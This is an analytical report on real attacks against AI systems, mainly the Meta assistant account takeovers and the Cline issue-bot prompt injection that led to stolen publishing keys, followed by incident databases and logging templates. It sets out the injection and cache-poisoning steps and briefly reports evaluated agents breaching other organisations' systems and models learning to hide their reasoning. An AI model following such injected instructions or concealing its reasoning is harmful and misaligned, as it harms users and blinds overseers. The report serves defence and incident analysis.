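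Other attackers wanted usernames to sell. The hackers behind the video said the short names they had seized were worth more than half a million dollars, a figure nobody else has confirmed. An intruder could also read private messages and see the owner's contact details and date of birth. Meta said it did not know what information, if any, the intruders had viewed.

Victims had very different experiences getting help. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, told Reuters that recovering an account took 5 to 10 minutes. CPO Magazine quotes another user who spent six hours looking for a human and received four broken links from the support AI.

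### Meta's response and two disputes

Meta discovered the attack on 31 May, the day instructions for it began to spread on Telegram. According to its letter, Meta switched off the tool that day and cancelled the reset links the faulty code had produced. It then made everyone whose account might be affected prove their identity before logging in again. Meta promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to look for similar flaws in account recovery on its other platforms. It planned to notify the affected people on 19 June and did not offer them identity theft protection.

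On 1 June, Stone announced that Meta had resolved the issue, but reports of takeovers continued. Wong said that after the announcement, somebody again changed the password of one account and took over a second one, with a four-letter username. Android Authority lists Esther Crawford, a Meta product director, among the people who supported the claim that the problem was continuing. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* also mentions attacks after the announcement.

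If Meta did disable the tool on 31 May, later takeovers must have had another cause. Attackers might have kept earlier access or found another flaw. According to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, Instagram reportedly began alerting victims that week with password reset notices. These may have caused some of the alarm, since a worried user could mistake them for another attack. The notices would not explain how Wong lost control of an account, so whether the first fix worked remains disputed.

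People also disagree about whether the attackers could log in to accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Meta said they could not, and so did the hackers who posted the video, who had no obvious reason to understate what they could do. But Engadget cites security researchers who said that two-factor authentication did not help, CPO Magazine reports similar complaints from victims, and Wong says that the four-letter account had it switched on.

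Part of the disagreement may be a misunderstanding. As Meta describes the bug, an attacker could reset the password of an account with two-factor authentication but could not then log in. The owner would find the password changed and might conclude that two-factor authentication had failed. Meta's total leaves out every account that had two-factor authentication, so it can't show whether the protection ever failed. Two-factor authentication probably blocked the method in the video, but nobody has publicly explained Wong's case.

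### What Meta has not published

Meta declined to give Reuters further details, and its letter does not break down the takeovers by date. The 20,225 accounts average about 460 a day between 17 April and 31 May. Daily figures would show whether the takeovers were that steady, in which case Meta missed a large attack for six weeks, or whether most happened in the last weekend, after the instructions had spread, and Meta therefore reacted fairly quickly.

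Meta has also not disclosed what the assistant was supposed to do before it accepted a new address, or how often it asked for a selfie. The attackers remain unidentified. No lawsuit or official inquiry specifically about the breach appears to be public.

### What Cline's bot could do

Cline makes an open-source AI agent that helps programmers write code. Most users install it as an extension to their code editor, and Cline has reported 5 million installs. It also offers a command-line version, the Cline CLI. Cline develops the software publicly on GitHub, where anyone can open an "issue" to report a bug.

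On 21 December 2025, Cline added an automated job, or workflow, in which Anthropic's Claude read and responded to each new GitHub issue. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is the company's account of what followed.

The workflow's access looked fairly limited. It could read Cline's code and write to issues, but it could not change the code. The only important secret it could directly access was the API key used to pay for Claude.

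### From an issue title to a publishing key

The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, worked out how an attacker could get from there to the keys for publishing Cline. The workflow copied each issue's title into Claude's prompt. Khan wrote an indirect prompt injection, a title that began like an error message and then told Claude to install a helper tool before continuing.

The address of the supposed tool began with Cline's name, because GitHub can serve code from someone's copy of a project through the original project's address. Installing a package can run a script that comes with it, so Claude had no chance to inspect the attacker's code before it ran. Khan tried the attack on a copy of the project, and Claude installed the package every time.

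The attacker's code was now running in Cline's issue-sorting workflow, which had no publishing keys. But that workflow shared a cache with another workflow that did have the keys, which it used to publish a test version of the product every night. GitHub's cache stores files such as downloaded software components so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again.

An attacker could not overwrite files in the cache but could fill it with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, which made GitHub delete the files that had gone unused the longest. The attacker could then save malicious files under the deleted files' names. GitHub used to clear an overfull cache only once every 24 hours, but since November 2025 it had done so immediately, so the attack took minutes. Khan had earlier released a program, Cacheract, that automated it.

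At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly workflow would load the malicious files, which could send the workflow's keys to the attacker. Those keys gave the same access as the keys for official releases. This was because, on the two marketplaces for the editor extension, each key gave access to everything from the same publisher. On npm, the public registry that distributes the command-line version, Cline used one package for both test and official releases.

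So the limits on what the bot could do to Cline's code did not protect the keys. Cline could have stopped the attack at several points, for example by not letting the bot run commands or the publishing workflow use the shared cache.

### From the first report to the unauthorised release

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and by email |
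| 8 and 18 January | Khan emails a Cline developer, then messages the chief executive, and gets no reply |
| 28 January | An unknown person opens an issue on Cline's real project with a prompt injection in the title |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly releases fail in a way that suggests a poisoned cache |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw; Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes and begins replacing its keys |
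| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they have working Cline keys; Khan passes this on to Cline |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old keys |
| 17 February | Someone uses an old key to publish version 2.3.0 of the Cline CLI |

Cline's post-mortem does not mention the intrusion of 28 January. Bargury (2026) reconstructed it in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, using an AI investigation tool and a public archive of GitHub activity. The attacker, using the account name "glthub-actions" with an "l" in place of the first "i", opened an issue, closed it about five minutes later and changed its title to "user error". The issue is no longer on GitHub, but the archive kept its original title, which closely resembled one from Khan's tests. Khan confirmed to Bargury that the copy of Cline used for those tests had been public until recently, so the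 attacker probably found the method there.

Whoever published Cline version 2.3.0 almost certainly had the key before 9 February, when Khan disclosed the flaw. Cline removed the vulnerable workflow half an hour after the disclosure, and the thief had to wait for a nightly release to collect the keys. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives the usual account, in which an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure, but the workflow was gone by then.

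Khan's blog post therefore did not cause the theft, though the public test copy may well have. Even so, Cline had 27 days between the private report and the intrusion to switch off one workflow. It later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

### The wrong key

Cline replaced its keys for the two extension marketplaces on 9 February. On npm, somebody deleted the wrong key and left the exposed one active. The team then checked npm's management page for the organisation and concluded that the exposed key was gone. The page showed no active keys, but only because it did not display the exposed one.

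Cline had a second chance to notice the problem when it received the anonymous message of 10 February. The sender claimed to have valid keys for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the extension marketplaces. The next day, Cline assured Khan that every old key no longer worked. It could have checked by trying the old npm key, and it now requires such a test. After the unauthorised release, the company told Khan it should have investigated the warning more carefully.

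Version 2.3.0 appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. The security company StepSecurity detected it 14 minutes later, according to a report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026). Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and then revoked the right key.

Cline then checked everything it had published since 21 December. It downloaded the npm releases and compared them file by file with the source code. For the editor extension, it checked that every version matched a recorded point in the code's history and an authorised run of a publishing workflow. It found no other unauthorised versions and no unauthorised changes to the source code.

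The check on the extension would expose a version published from another computer with a stolen key, but it would miss the attack that Khan described. In that attack, malicious files get into the authorised nightly workflow itself, so anything they altered there would still match an authorised run. Nothing indicates that this happened, but comparing the contents of the nightly extensions, as Cline did for npm, would have been stronger evidence that it had not.

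Cline has since stopped using AI to sort issues and removed the shared cache from workflows that handle publishing keys. It no longer uses long-lived keys on npm. Every new release there carries a cryptographic record of the code and workflow that produced it.

### Was the impact low?

The unauthorised version differed from the previous one in its version number and one added command, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Rizwan judged the impact on users to be low because the addition was harmless, the version was available for only about eight hours, and it affected only the command-line product. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data.

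Pelaseyed (2026), the co-founder of a company that makes security products for AI agents, had taken a graver view the day after the release: "the payload was benign. The vector was not." Bargury objected to the low severity rating in Cline's security advisory and thought the breach was as serious as a breach can be.

Cline rated the attack by what happened to its users, and it is probably right that the harm was real but modest, since the added command put unwanted software on their computers. Its critics rated the attack by what the attacker could have done, and there they have the better case. The attacker could just as easily have published a program that stole passwords, and none of Cline's safeguards would have stopped it. The danger may have been even greater before 9 February, if the attacker also had the keys to the editor extension, which had millions of users.

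Cline has not said how many people installed version 2.3.0. The AI Agent Knowledge Base's *Clinejection*, a wiki page, gives a figure of about 4,000 machines without a clear basis. The figure may be an estimate from the Cline CLI's download rate, which was about 90,000 a week, or roughly 4,300 in an average eight hours. Download counts can exceed the number of people who install a package, because automated systems also download packages and one person may do so several times.

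The attacker's identity is also unknown. Bargury suspects someone who hunts for security flaws for rewards, because the same account had just tested a project that the software company New Relic had set up for such people. The harmless addition fits that theory. But Cline had not given anyone permission to publish software to its users, and there is no direct proof that the person who opened the issue in January also published the release in February.

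### What the two cases share, and where they differ

In both attacks, an outsider typed a short request into a public channel, and an AI system with too much power acted on it. The rest of the damage came from long-known security weaknesses, such as a missing identity check and a key with more permissions than it needed. Meta responded by switching its tool off and Cline by removing its workflow, so neither emergency response depended on making the model harder to fool. Both companies also announced success early. Cline was wrong about its keys, and users disputed Meta's claim that it had resolved the problem.

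Meta's assistant carried out the kind of request it was built to handle, but the system failed to check who was asking. In the attack on Cline, an attacker diverted Claude from sorting bug reports and got it to install an unknown package. A more resistant model might have stopped that attack, but removing Claude's ability to run commands would have been more reliable.

Cline received a private warning before anyone attacked it, but no one has shown that Meta did. Meta's users lost control of their accounts. Cline's users avoided serious harm, mainly because the attacker chose not to install more harmful software.

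Outsiders can also check far more about the Cline attack than about the one on Meta. Cline's development was public, and an archive preserved the attacker's issue after it was deleted, which allowed Bargury to find an intrusion that Cline's post-mortem had left out. The records of the Instagram takeovers are on Meta's servers, so outsiders can compare Meta's account of the bug, the fix and the number of victims only with its letters, the hackers' posts and users' complaints.

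## Who records attacks on AI systems, and what do the records miss?

Several organisations keep records of what goes wrong with AI systems, and at least two of them list the attack on Meta. The largest collections draw on news articles, while security specialists write most of the smaller ones. None was designed to measure how often people attack AI systems, though researchers sometimes cite them as if they were.

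### Records built from the news

The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. Anyone can submit a report, which is usually a news article. Human editors review each report and attach it to a new or existing incident. The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). By mid-November, its incident numbers had reached 1828.

The editors label much of this by hand on a tight budget. In January 2026 the database's director appealed for sponsors among companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services, and offered them direct input into the database's development (McGregor, 2026, *Funding the AIID*). Such companies get more business when AI incidents look common, so it matters how much influence they get.

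Attacks on AI systems make up a small part of the collection. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) places 11 of them in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. At least three of the 11 were attacks on AI systems, including the Meta attack. In another, somebody hid a prompt injection in a petition to a Brazilian labour court, apparently to manipulate an AI tool called Galileu. In the third, a user of the social network X reportedly wrote a prompt in Morse code that got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. The group also includes incidents in which criminals used AI to break into ordinary computers, and one in which an agent tried to delete its owner's emails with no attacker involved.

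Some attacks on AI systems may also appear in other groups. Fraudsters in Ahmedabad reportedly used deepfakes to change the phone number linked to a businessman's record in Aadhaar, India's national identity system. Atherton lists the case under scams, although the fraudsters may have had to fool an automated face check. Anyone counting attacks therefore has to read each entry.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is about ten times as large as the AI Incident Database because software compiles it. The software collects news articles, groups those about the same event, and uses AI to summarise the event and label it an incident or a hazard. The monitor listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,565 in early December, an increase of roughly 230 a week. The AI Incident Database was adding about 11 a week that summer.

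Part of the difference arises because the software applies the OECD's definition of a hazard broadly. Of 18 entries dated 1 and 2 December 2026, seven were warnings about what AI might do, including one from Elon Musk about human extinction, and none recorded an attack on an AI system. The sample is small, but it shows that the total is not a count of attacks, or even of events in which something went wrong.

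The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is another independent collection. Its name indicates that it covers more than attacks or even incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* groups it with the AI Incident Database among non-governmental databases that lack support from the organisations whose cooperation they need.

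### Records written by security specialists

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists the steps in each attack and the techniques used at each step. It had 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organisation, later counted 57. Outsiders can propose cases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalogue every month and has published its first rapid analysis of a new incident.

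EC-Council describes all 57 as "real-world" case studies, which could mislead. Security researchers, not criminals, carried out the catalogued attacks on Proofpoint's email filter, ChatGPT's memory and Claude Code. Since September 2025 MITRE has labelled each technique by the strength of the evidence for it, and "feasible" means it has worked in a research setting. The labels apply to techniques, so readers still have to open a case study to find out whether the attacker was a criminal or a researcher.

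MITRE also runs a confidential scheme, launched in October 2024, through which anyone can report an attack or accident involving an AI system (MITRE, 2024). MITRE shares the information in anonymised form with a group of trusted contributors, and considers the submitter's organisation for membership of that group. Companies can therefore share information they would not make public. Outsiders cannot see the reports, and MITRE does not appear to have published how many it has received.

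OWASP, the software-security foundation, publishes a short selection of notable cases every quarter. According to Claw Times, the edition for early 2026 covered eight incidents, including a break-in at Mexican government agencies by attackers who used Claude. An SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP describes three cases highlighted in the third-quarter edition. In two of them, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems. Only the third could partly count as an attack on AI systems. It involved malware that spread through software packages and exploited, among other things, the configuration files of AI coding assistants.

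The AI Vulnerability Database records weaknesses rather than events. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its public site. They also cite an analysis of 500 attacks from a dataset under the MITRE ATLAS name. ATLAS has never had close to 500 case studies, so the figure must refer to something else.

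### Duplicates, headlines and confused roles

A count of reports largely measures press attention. The AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to Krawczyk and colleagues. That is about four reports per incident, but the number varies widely. Microsoft's chatbot Tay has 28 reports, while the Meta attack, which affected 20,225 people by Meta's count, has two.

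Combining the databases creates more duplicates, because the Meta attack is in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, and Tay is in both the AI Incident Database and ATLAS. A new article about an old event can also create a duplicate. The OECD's monitor has an entry dated 2 December 2026 on the $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books that Anthropic agreed to in 2025. If the monitor already had an entry for the settlement, it now counts it twice.

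News-based records also often lack detail, because the first articles appear before anyone has investigated. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Meta attack, *Incident 1510*, draws on early stories by 404 Media and the BBC. It gives an approximate date of 31 May, but Meta later dated the start of the breach to 17 April. The database's editors also add some cases late. The unauthorised release of Cline's software in February 2026 is incident 1680, but the numbering had reached only 1618 by the end of July, so they must have added it more than five months after the release.

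Which incidents get recorded depends on where the editors look. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases after noticing reports of manipulated media around an election there. He warns against reading such clusters as evidence of how often harm occurs. Searching another country's newspapers, or court records on face-recognition fraud, would probably produce another cluster.

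The entry for the Meta attack also lists "hackers" among the *deployers* of the system, alongside Meta and Instagram, even though they attacked a support assistant that Meta had deployed. Listing the perpetrator as a deployer makes sense in most of the database's misuse cases, because a scammer who makes a deepfake is using the AI tool. The core fields that Krawczyk and colleagues describe include the deployer, the system and the people harmed, but there is no separate field for an attacker, so an editor who wants to name the hackers has no obvious place to put them. A search for organisations whose systems had failed would return the hackers too.

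The monitor's entry, OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026), gives two accounts of the event. Its AI-written summary describes hackers exploiting a vulnerability, but the explanation of its label calls the event a malfunction in the chatbot's security logic. Both are defensible, since there was an attacker and a bug. A researcher separating malfunctions from attacks could therefore classify the event as either, depending on which sentence they read.

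The AI Incident Database has optional classifications for details such as the attacker's intent. These could help, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries lack them. A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to classify the reports instead. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers to test whether the models classify incidents as consistently as people do.

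### How under-reporting can reverse a comparison

Suppose that in one year attackers carry out 1,000 successful prompt injections against company chatbots, and fraudsters fool face-recognition checks 200 times. Most companies never notice the injections or keep quiet about them, so 2% become public. The frauds involve stolen money, police and trials, so 40% become public.

| | Attacks | Share that becomes public | Public records |
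|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Face-recognition fraud | 200 | 40% | 80 |

In this example, prompt injection is five times as common as face-recognition fraud, but a researcher who counted the records would conclude that the fraud was four times as common. Collecting more years of data would not help if the share of each type of attack that becomes public stayed the same. Dividing each count by that share would correct the error, but nobody knows the shares for real attacks.

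Trends can mislead in the same way. If prompt injections fell from 1,000 to 600 the next year, while new reporting rules or more curious journalists raised the share made public from 2% to 4%, the number of records would rise from 20 to 24. Attacks would appear to have increased by 20%, when they had actually fallen by 40%.

Some attacks are much easier to notice than others. The Meta attackers took over famous accounts and posted their method online, and Meta had to notify state authorities. If someone hides instructions in white text in an email and uses the recipient's AI assistant to steal a few documents, the victim may not know that anything happened.

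### Why do the records contain so little prompt injection?

In August 2026 OWASP published a new edition of its list of the ten biggest risks to applications built on language models. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. OWASP (2026) says it tested that judgement against thousands of incidents for the new edition.

According to ReversingLabs, a software-security company, the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort them. Of these records, 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The final ranking gave three-quarters of the weight to the practitioners' vote and one-quarter to the incidents, because the project's leaders did not want a single unusual year of imperfect data to override the vote.

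Prompt injection ranked first in both the practitioner vote and the final list. It would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked misinformation, meaning false output that people or software rely on, near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the incident data.

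OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect". It argues that security teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database, so the count understates the danger. This could well be part of the answer, but no incident count could contradict it. A high count would be taken as evidence that prompt injection is dangerous, and so would a low one, on the grounds that defenders were working hard to stop it. Testing the explanation would require figures on blocked attempts, which public incident databases do not collect.

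The explanation also does not fit well with a remark by Steve Wilson, the project's founder, who told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, defences outside the model, such as restricted permissions, would have to be the main reason for the low count.

A rival explanation is that most attackers don't use prompt injection because they have easier methods. Pustozerova and colleagues' finding about phishing and stolen credentials supports this, as do the crude image edits in the study of a phishing-page detector. The AI Incident Database's summer batch is at least consistent with it, with 27 incidents of AI-enabled scams and impersonation and only a handful of attacks on AI systems. According to SC Media, even OpenAI's agents got into the AI company Hugging Face partly through exposed credentials.

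This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Scam victims have more reason to talk to the police or the press than a company does when its chatbot leaks data, so the 27 may partly reflect reporting bias. Prompt injection can also take very little effort, as when an attacker typed one into the title of a Cline bug report. The rival explanation is well supported for cybercrime in general, but it is less clear whether it explains OWASP's count, because these studies don't show attackers choosing something else when they could have used prompt injection.

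OWASP's data may also have contributed to the gap. A vulnerability database lists flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, so many of the 7,714 "incidents" may not have harmed anyone. Such databases also mostly cover products with many users, and would probably miss an attack on a chatbot one shop built for itself. The categories overlap, too. If an attacker's hidden text makes an agent email customer records to a stranger, the case could go under prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, or "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Experts could not agree on whether the Meta attack was a prompt injection, and software that sorts thousands of short descriptions is unlikely to classify such cases more reliably.

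Deployers could test the two main explanations against their own logs. The logs should contain many serious injection attempts that defences stopped if OWASP is right, but few if attackers mostly prefer other methods.

### Questions the records can and cannot answer

The records are most useful for showing that an attack is possible outside a laboratory, and one well-documented case is enough for that. The fraud against the Chinese tax authority, for example, showed that criminals can get past a face-recognition check with a video. Detailed cases also help a deployer decide what to inspect. A company that uses an AI agent to sort bug reports can read about Cline and check whether its own agent shares a cache with the workflow that holds its publishing keys.

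The records can also give a minimum count of attacks, if someone has removed duplicates and checked that each case really was an attack. But they cannot show whether attacks are becoming more frequent or which kind is most common.

The records also can't show which company's system is safest. McGregor compares the problem to driverless cars, where a count of crashes means little without the number of miles driven. Suppose one email assistant has 10 recorded attacks in a million tasks and another has 50 in 100 million. The second has five times as many recorded attacks, but a twentieth of the rate. Outsiders don't know how many tasks most AI products have performed. Even if they did, the rate would depend on how many attacks each company noticed and disclosed. A company may have no recorded attacks because its defences are excellent, because it has very few users, or because nobody is looking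 for attacks.

### Should AI companies have their own sharing centre?

AI companies know of attacks on their systems that never reach the news. Some industries already have information sharing and analysis centres, where members exchange warnings about threats. McGregor counts about 19, and the one for financial services has worked with MITRE on ATLAS.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, propose a similar arrangement for AI, with dedicated, trusted systems through which AI companies, other industries and governments would share incident reports and threat intelligence. They consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists, whose scores ranked the idea second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Several authors work for companies that sell AI security services, and they disclose that some of the proposals could increase demand for those services,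 though their examples mainly concern testing, auditing and controlling AI systems. The scores reflect expert opinion and don't measure how many attacks such a system would prevent.

In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) suggests a mandatory repository under US federal oversight, so that officials could investigate first-hand reports. She also suggests an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers. A mandatory scheme would capture more of the missing cases than a voluntary one, but companies might report as little to a regulator as the rules allowed. Anonymous reports could fill some of the gaps, but they would be harder to verify.

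McGregor thinks that companies cooperate more readily on security than on accidents, because accident records can expose them to product-liability claims. But many attacks raise the same problem. A frank report on the Instagram takeovers would have had to describe Meta's missing address check as well as the hackers' method. Companies may therefore be least willing to share details of attacks that exposed their own mistakes, though other companies could probably learn the most from those.

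A sharing centre could at least collect the figures that the public databases lack. If all its members counted successful attacks, blocked attempts and completed tasks in the same way, it could publish combined rates without naming anyone.

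## What should the log and the report of an attack contain?

A company can share the details of an attack only if somebody recorded them. The text an AI agent was working on when it went wrong may disappear when the task ends, so the deployer has to decide beforehand what the log will keep. The choice depends on how the evidence will be used, and Pustozerova and colleagues point out that nobody has settled the precise goal of incident reporting.

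### What the evidence is for

The furniture shop's chatbot emailed forty customers' details to a stranger. To reproduce the failure, an engineer needs the planted review exactly as the chatbot read it, the customer's question, the shop's instructions to the chatbot and the model version. To find the cause, the engineer also needs to know what the email tool was allowed to do and what the shop had recently changed.

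Another shop that wants to protect itself needs to know only that somebody planted an instruction in a review and that the email tool accepted any address. A court deciding who was responsible would want to know who gave the chatbot the email tool, whether anyone had warned them, and whether somebody could have altered the records since. It might have little interest in reproducing the failure.

The log of an attack has to hold far more detail than most reports should disclose. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) makes separate recommendations for what an incident report should include and what developers and deployers should keep for investigators who ask. If an attacker gets a shop's chatbot to open forty customer orders, the shop's log has to show which orders they were, but a warning to other shops can leave out who the customers are.

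The log also has to cover activity that looked normal at the time. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services, in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A log that starts only when an alarm goes off would have missed the beginning of many of those incidents.

### A model that makes one prediction at a time

For an image classifier or a spam filter, six fields cover most of what an investigator needs: the input, the output, the model's version, the time, the user and the model's confidence.

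The log and the report must include the exact input file and the model version. If an attacker has altered each pixel of a photograph by two or three brightness levels, a compressed copy might lose the alterations, and the classifier might then classify the photograph correctly. An updated model may also give a different answer.

The remaining fields are most useful when compared across many queries. One wrongly rejected photograph looks like an ordinary error, but four hundred nearly identical photographs from one account within an hour, with the confidence dropping a little each time, look like somebody searching for the point where the decision changes.

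Sidhu and colleagues would add the system's settings and a dated record of every change to them. Ezell and colleagues give the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in the instructions that Grok received with every conversation. Someone with only the users' messages and Grok's replies could not have found that cause.

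Even all of these fields would have been of limited use in the fraud against the Chinese tax authority. They would not have shown whether the video came from the phone's camera. The phone could not have supplied reliable evidence of that either, because the criminals had modified its software.

### What an agent's log should add

An agent can read, plan and act many times before anything visibly goes wrong, so a report needs more than one input and one output. Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts what a report on an attacked agent would need, and drew up a preliminary list of 17 elements. They intend the list to extend existing reporting schemes, so a report still needs fields such as the model's version. The table groups most of the elements and applies them to the furniture shop.

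| What to record | What it could reveal about the leak |
|---|---|
| Messages between user and agent | The customer asked about a lamp and never requested an email |
| Reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working towards an answer | Whether the chatbot took the sentence in the review for an order from the shop |
| Origin and version of outside data | Which review it read, and whether its author edited it afterwards |
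| Reads and writes of memory | Whether the chatbot saved the instruction and followed it again with later customers |
| Autonomy, by design and in practice | Whether an employee should have approved the email, and whether anyone did |
| Tools available and tools used, with what the agent sent and got back | The address, and exactly which details went to it |
| The agent's identity and the chain of delegation | Whether it opened the orders with the customer's access or the shop's, and who set the task |
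| Other agents, and messages between them | Whether a second bot read the review and passed the instruction on |

Two of these rows separate what the designers intended from what happened. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this to Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use, so a list of permissions doesn't show which one an attacker exploited. The difference between design and events can also be the main finding. If the shop's design required an employee to approve each email and the log contains no approval, the shop should check its approval step before examining the model.

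Reasoning tokens require more careful interpretation. They may show how a prompt injection succeeded, but Ezell and colleagues cite research in which a model penalised for reasoning about cheating could learn to hide the behaviour. If the reasoning discusses the planted instruction, that is good evidence that the instruction influenced the chatbot, but if the reasoning never mentions it, that is only weak evidence that it had no influence.

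The experts' list also includes authentication tokens, the secret keys an agent uses to get into other systems. Copying live keys into a log would give thieves another place to find them. A deployer can usually record a fingerprint of the key instead, a short code that identifies the key without revealing it. The fingerprint would still show which key an intruder had used and which to revoke. Rizwan reports that Cline, after deleting the wrong key, began matching fingerprints when replacing keys.

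*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) draws on compliance guidance to add another useful field to the log, the outcome of each policy check. Deployers would then record the actions that a safeguard refused as well as those it allowed, which would give them the counts of blocked attacks that the public databases lack.

A log can be useless if it records everything at the lowest level. An agent that operates a web browser may leave thousands of entries for clicks at certain coordinates, when the investigator wants to know that it pressed "Approve". Pustozerova and colleagues call this the semantic gap and suggest translating such events into meaningful ones. The deployer should probably keep both versions for important actions, since the translation could be wrong.

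The deployer may also hold only part of the evidence. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that a deployer's log is better for seeing how a tool affected the agent, while the tool provider's log may be better for seeing what the tool did. To combine them, an investigator has to match entries from computers whose clocks may be out of sync. This is easier if the agent attaches the same reference number to an action in every log.

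Nobody knows how far back such records should go. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who corrupts an agent's memory gradually may go unnoticed for longer than the six months that EU law requires some logs to be kept. They also leave open which of the 17 elements should be compulsory. A small deployer that cannot keep them all should probably start with tool calls and outside data, which together show what the agent did and what may have led it to do so.

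### Three report templates

The European Commission, the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, have each written a template for incident reports. The Commission's draft, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is a form for companies to send to a national authority. The OECD's template has 29 items and is for anyone who wants to report an incident. CSET's template calls for the most technical documents. Dixon and Frase (2025) present it in *AI Incidents* as a basis for compulsory reporting.

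| | Commission draft | OECD | Dixon and Frase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Serious incidents | Incidents and hazards | Incidents and near misses |
| The system | Registration number, model, serial number, software version | Name, version and level of autonomy, all optional | Documents describing the system, the model and the training data |
| The cause | Free text, with a fuller analysis in the final report | A choice of links, such as direct cause or human error, and optional details | Technical factors, listed separately from human and organisational ones |
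| People affected | Estimated number of users | Groups, such as children or businesses | Users and non-users, the duration of the harm, and whether anyone can undo it |
| Especially useful after an attack | Whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment | Steps to reproduce the incident (optional) | Safeguards that were already in place |

According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the EU was seeking alignment with the OECD's framework, but the forms still differ considerably. The Commission's form has fields for a serial number, a batch number and the date when the "manufacturer" realised that it had to report. These fields suit a physical product such as a medical scanner better than a chatbot whose behaviour can change overnight with a new instruction. The Commission published a separate template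 for general-purpose models with systemic risk in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

The OECD's form has the opposite weakness, because it makes the system's name, the organisation behind it, the date and the country all optional. This makes sense for a victim who doesn't know which software made a decision, but not for a company reporting on its own system.

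The Commission's question about the number of users affected would also produce an odd answer for the attack on Meta, because the people using the support assistant were the attackers. The owners of the 20,225 accounts used Instagram, but many of them had probably never opened the assistant. Sidhu and colleagues avoid this problem in their own template, which counts users and non-users separately.

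Their template also lets reporters mark a date or number as known, estimated or unknown, and they want follow-ups as reporters learn more. The Commission's draft allows follow-ups too. Both features would have helped with the Instagram takeovers, whose reported starting date changed after Meta investigated.

None of the three older templates has a field for what the attacker could reach or a specific field for the agent's log. A company could describe both in the free text, but it could also submit a complete form without them.

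### An incident record for Cline

The attack on Cline, in which someone published an unauthorised version of the company's software, is unusually well documented. The record below combines fields from Sidhu and colleagues' template and the 23 experts' list, and uses only public facts.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| System | Claude, in Cline's automated workflow for answering bug reports | Known |
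| Model version | | **Blank** |
| Start date | 28 January 2026, when someone opened the malicious issue | Estimated |
| Detection date | 17 February, 14 minutes after the unauthorised release | Known |
| End date | 9 February (workflow removed) or 17 February (stolen key revoked) | Depends on the definition |
| Attacker's input | The issue's original title, preserved in a public archive | Known |
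| Agent's messages and reasoning | | **Blank** |
| Tools available | Running commands, reading the code, writing to issues | Known |
| Tools used on 28 January | | **Blank** |
| Access needed to start the agent | Any GitHub account | Known |
| Date of the key's theft | Probably between 28 January and 9 February | Estimated |
| Attacker's identity | | **Blank** |
| Harm | Unwanted software on users' computers | Known |
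| Number of computers | | **Blank** |
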